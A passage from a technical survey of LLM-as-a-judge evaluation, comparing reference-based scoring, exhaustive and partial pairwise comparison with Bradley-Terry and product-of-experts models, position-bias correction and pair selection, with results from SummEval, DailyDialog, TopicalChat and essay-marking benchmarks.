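Most of the 8.0-point gain on DailyDialog-GRADE, the best apparent argument here for comparing every pair, doesn't need the extra calls. Three references from the test set reach 54.9, which is 7.1 of the 8.0 points, with the same number of calls as three from DailyDialog. Their Spearman correlation of 56.5 is level with that of exhaustive comparison. The replies in this test set came from two chatbots, while the DailyDialog references came from people, so the test-set references probably help because chatbot replies are more closely matched with one another.

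On ConvAI2-USR the same change lowers Pearson slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9, so better-matched references explain none of the gain there. Comparing each reply with 299 others instead of three from the same set adds 4.1 points. Exhaustive comparison may therefore be better at measuring the size of differences, at least on this set. With only two sets, it's hard to know which result is more typical.

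Park and colleagues use DailyDialog references as their standard because responses from the test set may not always be available. But anyone with a batch of responses to score can draw three of them at random to use as references. Doing so raised the average Pearson correlation across all six test sets from 58.5 to 60.4, and the average Spearman correlation from 63.1 to 63.3.

The make-up of ConvAI2-USR also helps explain why so few comparisons work so well. For *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) built it from 60 conversations, each with three replies from chatbots and two from people. Three annotators gave the two human replies average ratings of 4.36 and 4.80 out of 5, while the chatbots averaged between 2.98 and 3.47. A judge can get a good correlation on such a set just by telling people from 2020-era chatbots, and the judge here was trained to pick out what people had really said. Finer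 distinctions between good replies could need more comparisons.

Comparing across all 300 replies also isn't the best use of the calls for every purpose. Each reply has 299 opponents, and 295 of them belong to other conversations. To pick the best reply to each message, it would be enough to compare each reply with the four others in its conversation. That would take 1,200 calls for the whole set in both orders, fewer than comparing with three references would take. But it would not put replies from different conversations on one scale, which shared references do.

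### What fine-tuning contributes

Without fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-chat did badly however many other responses it compared each response with. Exhaustive comparison reached 16.6 and 17.3 on DailyDialog-GRADE, and 30.1 and 29.8 on ConvAI2-USR. With fine-tuning, a single reference gave 42.2 and 56.1 on DailyDialog-GRADE, and 61.3 and 70.9 on ConvAI2-USR, using 600 calls instead of the 89,700 that exhaustive comparison needs.

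The labels of the two DailyDialog sets appear to be swapped in two of the paper's tables, on stability and on position bias. The position-bias table lists fine-tuned results of 42.2 and 56.1 under DailyDialog-Zhao, but the paper's main table of reference counts lists them under DailyDialog-GRADE. With the labels corrected, the original model scored 14.3 and 15.9 on DailyDialog-GRADE with one reference. Comparing every pair took about 150 times the computation and added 2.3 points of Pearson correlation and 1.4 of Spearman. Without the correction, the original model would appear to have scored 31.2 and 32.2 with one reference and lost about half of that when it compared every pair.

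Fine-tuning also made the choice of reference less important. Park and colleagues ran each judge 15 times, using a different single reference each time, and measured how much its correlation varied. The figures below have corrected labels and match the Spearman correlations elsewhere in the paper.

| Test set | Original model: mean | Standard deviation | Fine-tuned: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
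| DailyDialog-GRADE | 16.2 | 5.0 | 55.5 | 1.1 |
| DailyDialog-Zhao | 31.1 | 3.5 | 70.5 | 0.4 |
| TopicalChat | 42.6 | 2.8 | 71.9 | 0.5 |
| FED | 44.6 | 3.6 | 51.2 | 1.1 |

The order of the replies in the prompt also mattered less after fine-tuning. On FED, the original model's Pearson correlation was 41.4 when the scored reply came first and 23.3 when it came second. The fine-tuned model's largest such gap on any of the four sets was 4.9 points.

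The adversarial replies helped a lot on the hardest set. When Park and colleagues replaced them with random ones and kept the number of training examples the same, Spearman correlation fell from 56.4 to 39.6 on DailyDialog-GRADE, but by only 1.5 points on DailyDialog-Zhao. Adversarial replies have needed human writers, but a language model could probably write them now.

Training took one pass through 80,000 examples for the DailyDialog version and 65,000 for the ConvAI2 version. That is a little less than the number of prompts in one exhaustive comparison of 300 replies, though each training step takes more computation than a judge call. A developer trains the judge once and can then score any number of sets, so training is the better choice for a small judge. Most commercial judges can't be trained this way, and a stronger judge may not need it.

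### Ranking whole systems with newer judges

Newer judges can work with a single reference and no fine-tuning when the aim is to rank systems. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used answers from 22 language models to 750 user requests. Each judge compared every pair of answers to each request, which took 173,250 comparisons. The researchers then worked out how each judge would have ranked the models if it had compared them all with a single reference model, which takes 16,500 comparisons. They tried each of the 22 models as the reference.

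They checked the rankings against Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. They measured agreement with the Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Like the other measures here, it is scaled so that 100 is perfect.

| Judge | One reference, average of 22 choices | All pairs |
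|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.0 | 49.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 41.3 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.3 | 33.3 |

Using one reference took a tenth of the comparisons and scored at most 1.5 points lower on average than comparing all pairs, and with Qwen3 8B it scored slightly higher. The average includes some poor choices of reference, because a reference much stronger or weaker than the other models gives a worse ranking.

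These results are less favourable to references than they look. Each model's score rests on 750 requests, so errors on single requests largely cancel out, which can't happen when scoring one response. A developer can also save calls by using fewer requests. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the average correlation from exhaustive comparison changed little between 50 and 750 requests, although it varied more from sample to sample when there were few requests. With one reference, it took about 600 requests to come close to that correlation. Using one reference on 750 requests takes 16,500 comparisons, which is enough to compare all pairs on 71 requests. That might give an equally good ranking on average, with fewer answers to generate.

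Part of the reason is that a reference leaves many differences unmeasured. If two models both clearly beat the reference on a request, the judge's verdicts don't show which did better. Even with the most informative reference, the two models in a pair got the same verdict 39% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore advise against using a shared reference when there is a good alternative. With three models, comparing all three pairs takes no more calls than comparing each model with an outside reference.

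The loss can be larger when a judge's rankings are used for training. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a travel-planning model on rankings of its own attempts. Its win rate against a fixed baseline rose from 16.4% to 27.8% when the attempts were ranked using one reference, and to 32.9% when all pairs were compared.

### References written for each source

PairEval's references come from unrelated conversations, and the judge needed training to use them. Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, instead had a language model write new references for each article, conversation or story idea. For an article, the model first writes the worst possible summary on a given quality, such as coherence, and then the best possible one. It then fills in the levels between them, writing each new summary to be better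 than one existing summary and worse than another. This produces five references, numbered from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

The judge compares the summary under test with each reference, in one order only, and answers "Better", "Worse" or "Similar". The score weights the probabilities of these answers by the reference's number:

s = Σ i × (P(better than reference i) − P(worse than reference i)), for i from 1 to 5

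A summary that clearly beats references 1 to 3 and clearly loses to 4 and 5 scores 1 + 2 + 3 − 4 − 5 = −3. One that beats all but the best scores 5, and one that beats all five scores 15. One that loses to all five scores −15, and one that beats only the worst scores −13. The formula therefore leaves wider gaps between good summaries than between bad ones. If the judge's verdicts were this clear, the uneven gaps wouldn't affect the published results, which are Spearman correlations among responses to the same source and depend only on rank order.

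Lawrence and colleagues varied the number of reference responses on SummEval, using Llama-3 8B both to write the references and to judge the summaries. The table adds the number of model calls needed to score one article's 16 summaries on one quality.

| References (N) | Spearman | Judge calls | References to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.83 | 32 | 2 |
| 3 | 36.58 | 48 | 3 |
| 5 | 37.43 | 80 | 5 |
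| 9 | 37.80 | 144 | 9 |

The third reference adds 1.75 points, while the sixth through ninth add only 0.37 combined. Using nine references also takes more calls than the 120 needed to compare every pair of summaries in one order. So there is little reason to use more than five references for a set of this size.

The quality of the references mattered more than their number. When Llama-3.1 8B wrote them, the correlation rose from 37 to 42. When Mistral-7B or OLMo-2-7B wrote them, it fell to 22 and 20, below the 34 that Llama-3 8B achieved by scoring summaries directly. Changing the judge to Llama-3.1 8B raised the correlation to 45 with no extra calls. References from a weak model can therefore give worse results than direct scoring, and a developer would need some human ratings to notice.

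The method also depends heavily on token probabilities. The correlation fell from 37.4 to 9.4 when one sampled verdict per reference replaced the probabilities. Ten samples gave 21.2, and even a thousand gave only 36.4. This seriously limits the method's use with most commercial judges.

Lawrence and colleagues did not run exhaustive comparison, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost by using written references instead of comparing all pairs. With Mistral-7B as the judge, their method reached 30 on SummEval, while the exhaustive comparisons by Liusie and colleagues reached 38 with a model of the same name. The prompts differed, and the model versions may have too, so the gap is only a rough indication that comparing all pairs works better.

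Lawrence and colleagues compared their reference-based method with PairS, which sorts responses by comparing them with each other. With Llama-3 8B, their method scored about the same as PairS on SummEval (37 to 36), lower on TopicalChat (46 to 49) and much higher on HANNA (43 to 30). But direct scores weighted by probability also beat PairS on HANNA, at 38.

Written references make the least sense for TopicalChat. Comparing each of a conversation's six replies with five references takes 30 calls, as many as comparing every pair of replies in both orders. Writing the references takes another five calls, and all 35 calls cover only one quality. If one order is enough, comparing every pair takes 15 calls. Including the writing, using five references takes fewer calls than comparing all pairs in both orders once a source has at least seven responses, and fewer than comparing them in one order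 once it has at least 12.

Writing a reference also takes more work than judging, because a reference is a whole text and a verdict is one word. Covering SummEval's 100 articles and four qualities takes 2,000 reference summaries, more than the 1,600 summaries that need scores. The extra work is hardest to justify when every source is new, as in a live chatbot, where each reply would need its own five references. PairEval instead uses the same three conversations for every reply.

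### Scoring a single new response

With stored references, the judge can score a single new response, which is impossible when responses are only compared with others in the same set. The score also doesn't depend on which other responses are being evaluated. Under exhaustive comparison, it does. A response that wins 12 of its 15 comparisons has a win ratio of 0.80, but if a developer adds ten stronger responses to the set, the ratio drops to 0.48.

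A judge can also score a response by itself in a single call, but the result may be unreliable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate each response ten times with some randomness in the sampling, and at least one rating in five differed from the most common one. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses seem good when the judge has nothing to compare them with. A reference provides that contrast, and training can provide some of it too, as DirectEval's rankings suggest.

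A stable score makes it possible to set a pass mark. A company might, for instance, have a person check any chatbot reply that scores below it. Lawrence and colleagues give such thresholds as the main reason for their method, but they tested only how well it ranks responses to the same source. A threshold has to work across sources, so a score of 5 for one article needs to mean about the same as a 5 for another, even though each article has its own references.

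Sharing the references doesn't guarantee this either. The same fine-tuned judge scored the two example replies from Park and colleagues, which came from different test sets. The reply from DailyDialog-GRADE scored 0.33, although people placed it in the top 9% of its set. The reply from TopicalChat scored 0.47, although people placed it slightly below the middle of its set. A pass mark of 0.40 would have rejected the first reply and accepted the second. On DailyDialog-Zhao, many of PairEval's scores bunched around 0.5, so a small change in the pass mark could alter the verdict on many replies. A developer who wants a pass mark would therefore need human ratings for each type of conversation to set it, and would have to check it again after any change to the judge, the prompt or the references.

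## The case for comparing some of the pairs and estimating the rest

A developer can compare the responses in a batch with each other without running every pair. If the judge compares each response with only three or four others, the number of calls grows in proportion to M, as it does with references, but each call counts towards two scores instead of one. Nobody has to choose or write references. The drawback is that responses are compared with different opponents, so chance affects their scores. The scoring rule therefore has to account for which responses were compared with each other.

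### Why a simple average goes wrong

Suppose a set has four responses, A, B, C and D, and the judge compares three of the six possible pairs. It gives A a probability of 0.65 of being better than C and 0.40 of being better than B, and it gives B a probability of 0.30 of being better than D. The two probabilities in each pair add up to 1, so C gets 0.35 against A, B gets 0.60 against A, and D gets 0.70 against B.

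| Response | Opponents | Average probability | Win ratio | Score from differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, B | 0.525 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| B | A, D | 0.450 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| C | A | 0.350 | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| D | B | 0.700 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The average probability puts A above B, although the judge preferred B when it compared the two. A's average includes a comparison with C, the weakest response, while B's includes one with D, the strongest. A and B have the same win ratio, since each has one win and one loss.

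The last column uses differences instead. If p − 0.5 measures how much better one response is than another, then A is 0.15 above C, B is 0.10 above A, and D is 0.20 above B. Setting A's score to zero determines the other three scores, and the order becomes D, B, A, C.

Running the other three pairs would give the same order if the judge were consistent. The scores imply that B would get 0.75 against C, and that D would get 0.80 against A and 0.95 against C. The averages over all three opponents would then be 0.82 for D, 0.55 for B, 0.42 for A and 0.22 for C. Real judges make errors, and with only three comparisons every error directly affects the scores, so in practice a developer runs more than the minimum.

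### The Bradley-Terry model

The same problem arises in sport, where teams in a league may not all have played each other. Ernst Zermelo published a method for scoring tournaments in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that now bears their names in 1952. As before, sᵢ is the strength of response i, and σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) is the predicted probability that it beats j. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if i beat j and 0 if it lost. The probability of all the observed results together, called the likelihood, is then:

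L = Π σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)^yᵢⱼ × (1 − σ(sᵢ − sⱼ))^(1 − yᵢⱼ), multiplied over the pairs that the judge compared

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make L as large as possible. No formula gives them directly, so a computer improves a first guess step by step. L depends only on the differences between strengths, so one strength can be set to zero.

The best fit still matches each response's predicted wins to its actual wins, but when pairs are missing, its ranking is no longer the same as ranking by win ratio. If two responses each won half their comparisons, the one that faced stronger opponents gets a higher estimated strength.

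The score the model gives a response depends on how strong its opponents were and how many of them it beat, but hardly at all on which ones it beat. Beating a strong opponent and losing to a weak one gives practically the same score as the reverse. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, is therefore slightly misleading when it describes the model as giving more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

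When there are few comparisons, wins and losses alone may not give finite strengths. In the example, D beat B, B beat A and A beat C, so moving the four strengths further apart always raises the likelihood. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this happens whenever the comparisons link all the responses without forming a loop, and adds a penalty for large strengths to keep them finite. Liusie and colleagues instead add a small fraction of a win, 1/(M − 1), to each comparison. Either fix gives usable scores, but the spacing between them depends partly on the size of the penalty or the added fraction. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, therefore uses only the order of the systems when one of them wins nearly every comparison.

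### Keeping the judge's probabilities

Bradley-Terry in this form treats a probability of 0.51 and one of 0.99 as the same win. In *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie and colleagues keep the difference by using a product of experts, a machine-learning method that combines several pieces of evidence by multiplying probability distributions. Each comparison is one "expert". It supplies a distribution f over the possible differences in score between two responses, given the judge's probability pᵢⱼ that i is better than j. If s stands for the whole list of scores, then:

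P(s | all comparisons) ∝ Π f(sᵢ − sⱼ | pᵢⱼ)

The estimated scores are the ones that make this product largest. Nothing in the formula requires every pair to be present.

Multiplying assumes that the errors in different comparisons are independent. Licht and colleagues note that ordinary Bradley-Terry makes the same assumption. The errors in two verdicts on the same pair in opposite orders are not independent, so *What Proves You Wrong* counts those verdicts as one result. Counting them separately would double the apparent amount of evidence.

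One choice of expert is the soft Bradley-Terry form:

f(sᵢ − sⱼ | pᵢⱼ) = (1/Zᵢⱼ) × σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)^pᵢⱼ × (1 − σ(sᵢ − sⱼ))^(1 − pᵢⱼ)

This is the earlier likelihood with the probability pᵢⱼ in place of the win or loss yᵢⱼ. The constant Zᵢⱼ = π/sin(πpᵢⱼ) makes the distribution add up to 1 and doesn't affect which scores are best. The distribution peaks where sᵢ − sⱼ equals ln(pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)), so a probability of 0.65 corresponds to a difference of 0.62. In the four-response example, the scores are 1.25 for D, 0.41 for B, 0 for A and −0.62 for C. They are finite without a penalty because no probability is exactly 0 or 1.

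The other choice is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on α(pᵢⱼ − β) with the same width for every comparison. The constant α only sets the units and can be 1, while β is the probability an average pair should get, which is 0.5 for an unbiased judge. Liusie and colleagues checked these assumptions against human ratings and found that the average difference in human score rose roughly linearly with the judge's probability, while the spread stayed fairly constant.

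With Gaussian experts, the best scores minimize the total squared error (least squares), and linear algebra gives them in one step. Each comparison becomes a row with 1 in the first response's column, −1 in the second's and a target of p − 0.5. An extra row sets A's score to zero.

| Row | A | B | C | D | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A set to zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A against C | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.15 |
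| A against B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| B against D | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.20 |

Call the four middle columns the matrix W and the last column m. The solution is:

s = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀm

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and the −1 marks a matrix inverse. Multiplying out gives one equation per response:

| Equation for | Coefficient of s_A | of s_B | of s_C | of s_D | Right-hand side |
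|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.10 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.15 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Adding the four equations leaves s_A = 0. The equation for C then gives s_C = −0.15, the equation for A gives s_B = 0.10, and the equation for D gives s_D = 0.30. These are the scores in the first table.

Rearranging the equation for B shows how the correction works. A response's score is its opponents' average score plus its own average probability, minus 0.5. B's opponents average 0.15 and B's average probability is 0.45, so B scores 0.10. A's opponents average −0.025 and A's average probability is 0.525, so A scores 0.

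The method also reconciles comparisons that disagree. Suppose the judge then compares D with C and gives D a margin of only 0.85, where the existing scores imply 0.95. The four comparisons now form a loop, and the differences around it should sum to zero but are off by 0.10. Least squares spreads this error evenly, 0.025 to each comparison, and D falls from 0.30 to 0.25. With enough loops, a single bad verdict has little effect on the scores.

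The choice between the two forms seems to matter little. Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, tried five forms with FlanT5-3B on complete SummEval sets, and all scored 42.3 or 42.4. Much of that agreement again comes from the arithmetic of complete sets. But with very few comparisons, Liusie and colleagues found that the Gaussian form sometimes gave poor results, so soft Bradley-Terry is the safer default.

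A product of experts can also include direct scores. Fathullah and Gales had the judge rate each summary from 1 to 10, then used the mean and variance of its probability distribution over the ratings as another Gaussian expert. This raised the correlation from 42.3 to 43.2 with 16 extra calls per article.

### One order or both

A developer can judge each pair in only one order, use the second call to compare a different pair, and correct for position bias afterwards. Liusie and colleagues estimate the bias from the verdicts. When the order of each pair is random, the responses shown first are no better on average than those shown second, so an unbiased judge should give the first response an average probability of 0.5 of being better. The average was 0.51 for Mistral-7B and 0.78 for Llama2-7B.

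In the Gaussian form, β becomes this observed average instead of 0.5. With Llama2-7B, where the average is 0.78, a response shown first that gets 0.70 has done worse than usual, so its difference counts as −0.08 instead of +0.20. For soft Bradley-Terry, the correction subtracts ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27 from the difference that each verdict implies, so a verdict of 0.70 gives a difference of −0.42. Cai and colleagues trace the position term to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. Fathullah and Gales call it home advantage and fit it together with the scores.

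The correction greatly improved Llama2-7B's results when each pair was shown in only one order, but hardly changed Mistral-7B's. After correction, using one order or both performed about equally for the same number of calls. With few calls, one order was often better because it compares each response with twice as many opponents. With more calls, using both orders sometimes had a slight advantage.

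Shibata and Miyamura tested a correction for position bias in essay marking that requires a second call for every pair. For Mistral-7B, which changed 51.4% of its verdicts on TOEFL11 when the order was reversed, their correction raised kappa from 0.510 to 0.536. For GPT-4o, it raised kappa by 0.004 on ASAP and lowered it by 0.003 on TOEFL11. With a judge as consistent as GPT-4o, using the second call to compare a new pair would probably help more than repeating the same one.

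Estimating a bias that the judge doesn't have can also make the results less accurate. In a simulation with an unbiased judge, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that a model with bias terms recovered 79% of the true top responses, while ordinary Bradley-Terry recovered 86%. That model also allows for features such as length, which can correlate with quality. A single term for position should reduce accuracy less, because random ordering keeps position unrelated to quality.

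### What a fifth of the comparisons achieves

The main test of partial comparison uses random subsets that Liusie and colleagues drew from the complete SummEval results. With 48 of an article's 240 calls, the judge compares 24 of the 120 pairs in both orders, so each summary is compared with three others on average.

The table gives the average Spearman correlation with human ratings over the four qualities, with the change from the full 240 calls in brackets.

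| Judge | Win ratio | Bradley-Terry | Average probability | Soft Bradley-Terry | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 21.6 (−6.2) | 23.4 (−4.5) | 24.0 (−4.4) | 26.8 (−1.6) | 26.6 (−1.8) |
| Llama2-13B | 30.8 (−8.5) | 33.1 (−6.2) | 33.7 (−5.6) | 37.7 (−1.6) | 37.3 (−2.0) |
| Mistral-7B | 29.7 (−8.4) | 31.9 (−6.2) | 31.1 (−6.6) | 33.2 (−4.5) | 32.8 (−4.9) |
| FlanT5-3B | 34.1 (−9.5) | 36.6 (−7.0) | 38.4 (−5.9) | 42.6 (−1.7) | 42.4 (−1.9) |
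| FlanT5-11B | 31.2 (−8.8) | 33.4 (−6.6) | 34.7 (−5.8) | 38.5 (−2.0) | 38.4 (−2.1) |

When FlanT5-3B compares only some of the pairs instead of all of them, the win ratio's score falls from 43.6 to 34.1, while soft Bradley-Terry's falls only from 44.3 to 42.6. Across the five judges, the win ratio loses 6.2 to 9.5 points and soft Bradley-Terry loses 1.6 to 4.5. With soft Bradley-Terry, the 192 extra calls per article needed to compare every pair add two points or less for four of the five judges.

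Unlike the win ratio, soft Bradley-Terry uses the probabilities and allows for the strength of opponents. Averaged over the five judges, allowing for opponents alone adds 2.2 points to the win ratio, using probabilities alone adds 2.9, and doing both adds 6.3, more than the two separate gains combined. This is probably because three wins or losses give little information about an opponent's strength, so correcting for it helps less without the probabilities.

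Mistral-7B is the exception, with a loss of 4.5 points. Its probabilities seem to add less information than the other judges' do, since soft Bradley-Terry was only 1.3 points ahead of the version that uses only wins and losses.

Using the probabilities helps more when the results are measured by Pearson correlation. With FlanT5-3B, soft Bradley-Terry reached 48.3 from 48 calls, while the win ratio reached 44.1 from all 240. Soft Bradley-Terry with 48 calls also beat the win ratio with 240 by about a point for FlanT5-11B and Llama2-13B. With these judges, someone who needs to know how far apart two summaries are would gain more from the better scoring rule than from making five times as many calls.

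The results varied little from one random draw to another, with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points for soft Bradley-Terry. But each result is an average over 100 articles, and the ranking of the 16 summaries for any single article would vary much more. This matters to a developer who has only one set to rank.

TopicalChat has only six replies per conversation, so fewer calls can be saved. Using 18 of the 30 calls, soft Bradley-Terry lost 1.1 to 1.9 points for four judges and gained 0.7 for FlanT5-3B. The win ratio lost 3.1 to 5.8 points. Large sets offer much bigger savings, and the same researchers also tested HANNA's stories and a collection of exam questions.

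Liusie and colleagues also compared soft Bradley-Terry, using 48 calls, with G-Eval's direct scores, which take 16. Averaged over the four SummEval qualities, soft Bradley-Terry reached about 33 with Mistral-7B, against 27 for G-Eval. With Llama2-7B, the averages were about 27 and 16. The second gap may be due more to the prompts than to comparison, because G-Eval reached 27.0 in the 2023 experiment with Llama2-chat-7B, level with soft Bradley-Terry here.

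A similarly rough comparison is possible with a method that uses written references. With Mistral-7B, partial comparison reached 33.2 with 48 calls, while the method of Lawrence and colleagues reached 30 with 80 calls and five written references per article. These figures give no reason to prefer references when the whole batch is available.

Running all 24,000 calls for one SummEval quality took about an hour on one graphics processor with Llama2-7B and two and a half hours with FlanT5-11B. Cutting four-fifths of that work saves little money for someone who runs the evaluation once. It saves more with an expensive commercial judge, or for a developer who repeats the evaluation after every change to a system.

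### Choosing the pairs in advance

Choosing pairs at random can leave one summary with a single opponent and another with six. The Gaussian form makes it possible to choose better pairs before the judge sees any of them, because the uncertainty in the scores depends only on W, the matrix that records which pairs the judge compares, and not on the verdicts. Liusie and colleagues show that the probability of the best-fitting scores is proportional to the square root of det(WᵀW), where det is the determinant, a single number calculated from a matrix. A larger determinant means a narrower distribution and so more certain scores.

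The determinant here counts the ways of picking M − 1 comparisons that link all M responses. The three comparisons in the four-response example link all four responses in only one way, so the determinant is 1. With all six pairs, it is 16. If the comparisons leave the responses in two separate groups, the determinant is 0 and the groups can't be put on one scale.

Checking every possible set of pairs would take too long, so the method adds one pair at a time. Let V = (WᵀW)⁻¹. The next pair is the one with the largest value of:

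Vᵢᵢ + Vⱼⱼ − 2Vᵢⱼ

This value is proportional to the variance of the estimated difference between i and j, so the method picks the pair whose difference is least certain. In the example, the value is 1 for pairs the judge has already compared, 2 for B with C and for A with D, and 3 for C with D. Each new pair multiplies the determinant by one plus its value. Comparing C with D raises the determinant from 1 to 4 and gives every response two opponents, while comparing B with C raises it only to 3.

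At 48 calls per article, choosing pairs this way instead of at random raised soft Bradley-Terry by 0.5 to 0.8 points, depending on the judge. The win ratio gained more, 1.4 to 1.9 points, probably because it has no other protection against an uneven sample of pairs. The gain requires no extra judge calls, but it shrinks to almost nothing as the number of comparisons grows. A version based on soft Bradley-Terry also uses the scores so far, so it can't choose the pairs in advance.

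Giving each response about the same number of opponents is simpler and needs no matrix. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* repeatedly pairs a question with the eligible candidate that has had the fewest comparisons, breaks ties at random and never repeats a pair. This doesn't guarantee that the comparisons link every response to every other, directly or indirectly, but with about 40 opponents for each question, a missing link is very unlikely.

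### When the probabilities are hidden

Liusie and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less effective when a judge returns only verdicts, as most commercial judges do. Ordinary Bradley-Terry still works in that case. With 48 calls, it was about two points better than the win ratio for every judge, but 4.5 to 7.0 points worse than it was with all the calls.

When every pair is compared, using only the judge's verdicts instead of its probabilities does little or no harm to the ranking. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) had eight newer open models compare every pair in SummEval, then fitted Bradley-Terry to the wins and losses alone and to the probabilities. The wins and losses gave the better ranking for six of the eight models, by up to 2.9 points. The researchers attribute this to inconsistency among the probabilities. A judge may prefer i to j, j to k, and k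 to i, and no set of scores can fit all three preferences. Reducing each probability to a win or a loss discards some of that noise.

Probabilities may still help when most pairs are missing. For the five older judges, the two versions were also within a point of each other on complete sets, but at 48 calls the version with probabilities was ahead by 1.3 to 6.0 points. Qian and colleagues used only complete sets, so it is unclear how much probabilities from newer judges would help with incomplete ones.

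Position bias probably explains why soft Bradley-Terry scored nine points higher than average probability for Llama-3.1-8B. Every pair was present, so the two methods should have ranked responses identically. The researchers corrected the probabilities for position before fitting Bradley-Terry but apparently not before averaging them.

Pooling several judges is another possible substitute for probabilities. Fitting ordinary Bradley-Terry to the verdicts of all eight judges together reached 47.3, compared with an average of 39.6 for the judges individually, but it took eight times as many calls as using one judge. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 50.0, but a developer without human ratings wouldn't know which judge was best. Qian and colleagues raised the pooled result to 50.5 by giving more weight to judges whose verdicts were consistent, but this version used the probabilities.

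A common approach in 2026 is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders and treat a disagreement as a draw. Each pair then scores 0, 0.5 or 1, which restores some of the information about close calls. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* did this for 667 medical exam questions, using 13,520 pairs, about 6% of those possible, and then fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a small penalty. The resulting scores agreed better with the questions' real difficulty than the same judge's direct ratings did, but they took about 40 calls per question instead of one.

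Methods differ in how they handle ties. *OSCAR* (2026) counts a tie as half a win when it fits Bradley-Terry to people's votes on MT-Bench. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) takes the majority of three labels for each pair and enters a tie as two comparisons, one won by each side, which gives a tie twice the weight of a clear win. *What Proves You Wrong* fits the model only to pairs with the same winner in both orders and lists the rest separately, on the grounds that averaging would hide which comparisons the judge can't resolve. The list is useful, but leaving those pairs out of the fit discards evidence that the two responses are close.

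### Learning the scores from the text

Bradley-Terry knows nothing about a response except its results. LCES, the essay-marking method of Shibata and Miyamura, also uses the text, and it needs no token probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 pairs of essays at random.
2. Show each pair to the judge in both orders. The judge writes one sentence of reasoning and answers with the better essay or "tie". If the two answers disagree, the pair counts as a tie.
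3. Convert each essay into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, using a separate language model.
4. Train RankNet, a small neural network, to turn an embedding into a score. The training makes σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) as close as possible to the label, which is 1, 0.5 or 0.
5. Stretch the scores so that the lowest and highest match the ends of the marking scale.

The fourth step uses the same formula as soft Bradley-Terry, but each score has to be a function of the essay's text, so a comparison involving one essay also affects the scores of others like it. Using GPT-4o as the judge, Shibata and Miyamura varied the number of pairs from 50 to 10,000, and RankNet agreed better with human marks than Bradley-Terry did throughout. RankNet has an advantage at 50 pairs because those pairs include at most 100 essays, and Bradley-Terry can't tell apart essays that the judge never saw.

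The standard 5,000 pairs take 10,000 calls. If each essay topic has its own 5,000 pairs, an ASAP topic with 180 test essays gets about 55 comparisons per essay, while the SummEval experiment had three per summary. The results below therefore support sampling pairs, but not sampling very few.

Unlike kappa, Spearman correlation doesn't depend on how well the scores are spread across the marking scale. The table shows LCES's lead on both measures over the stronger direct method, which marks traits separately.

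| Judge | ASAP, kappa | ASAP, Spearman | TOEFL11, kappa | TOEFL11, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.106 | +0.148 | −0.058 | −0.090 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.289 | +0.255 | +0.235 | +0.052 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.279 | +0.154 | +0.277 | +0.059 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.145 | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.033 |
| GPT-4o | +0.162 | +0.143 | +0.113 | +0.035 |

On ASAP, comparison clearly put the essays in a better order. On TOEFL11, most of the apparent gain came from how the scores were spread across the scale, and the order improved for only four judges, by 0.03 to 0.06. A developer could get some of the same benefit by stretching the direct marks across the scale, without any comparisons.

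With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, LCES reached a kappa of 0.670 on ASAP without using any human marks. Two systems trained on marked essays from other topics reached 0.658 and 0.678, and the best system trained on marked essays from the same topic reached 0.792.

Once trained, the network can score a new essay without any judge calls. Shibata and Miyamura trained it on comparisons among 90% of the essays, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used it to score the other 10%. Kappa was 0.629 on ASAP and 0.641 on TOEFL11, compared with 0.630 and 0.658 when the judge compared the test essays directly. Stored references therefore lose one of their main advantages, at least for essays on a familiar topic.

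The network's scores depend on what the embedding captures. On TOEFL11, four embedding models gave kappas between 0.601 and 0.663. That range is wider than the gap between GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B as judges. The stretching step also relies on the sample containing both very good and very bad essays. In a class where everyone writes well, the weakest essay would still get the lowest mark on the scale.

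## The case for choosing each comparison from the results so far

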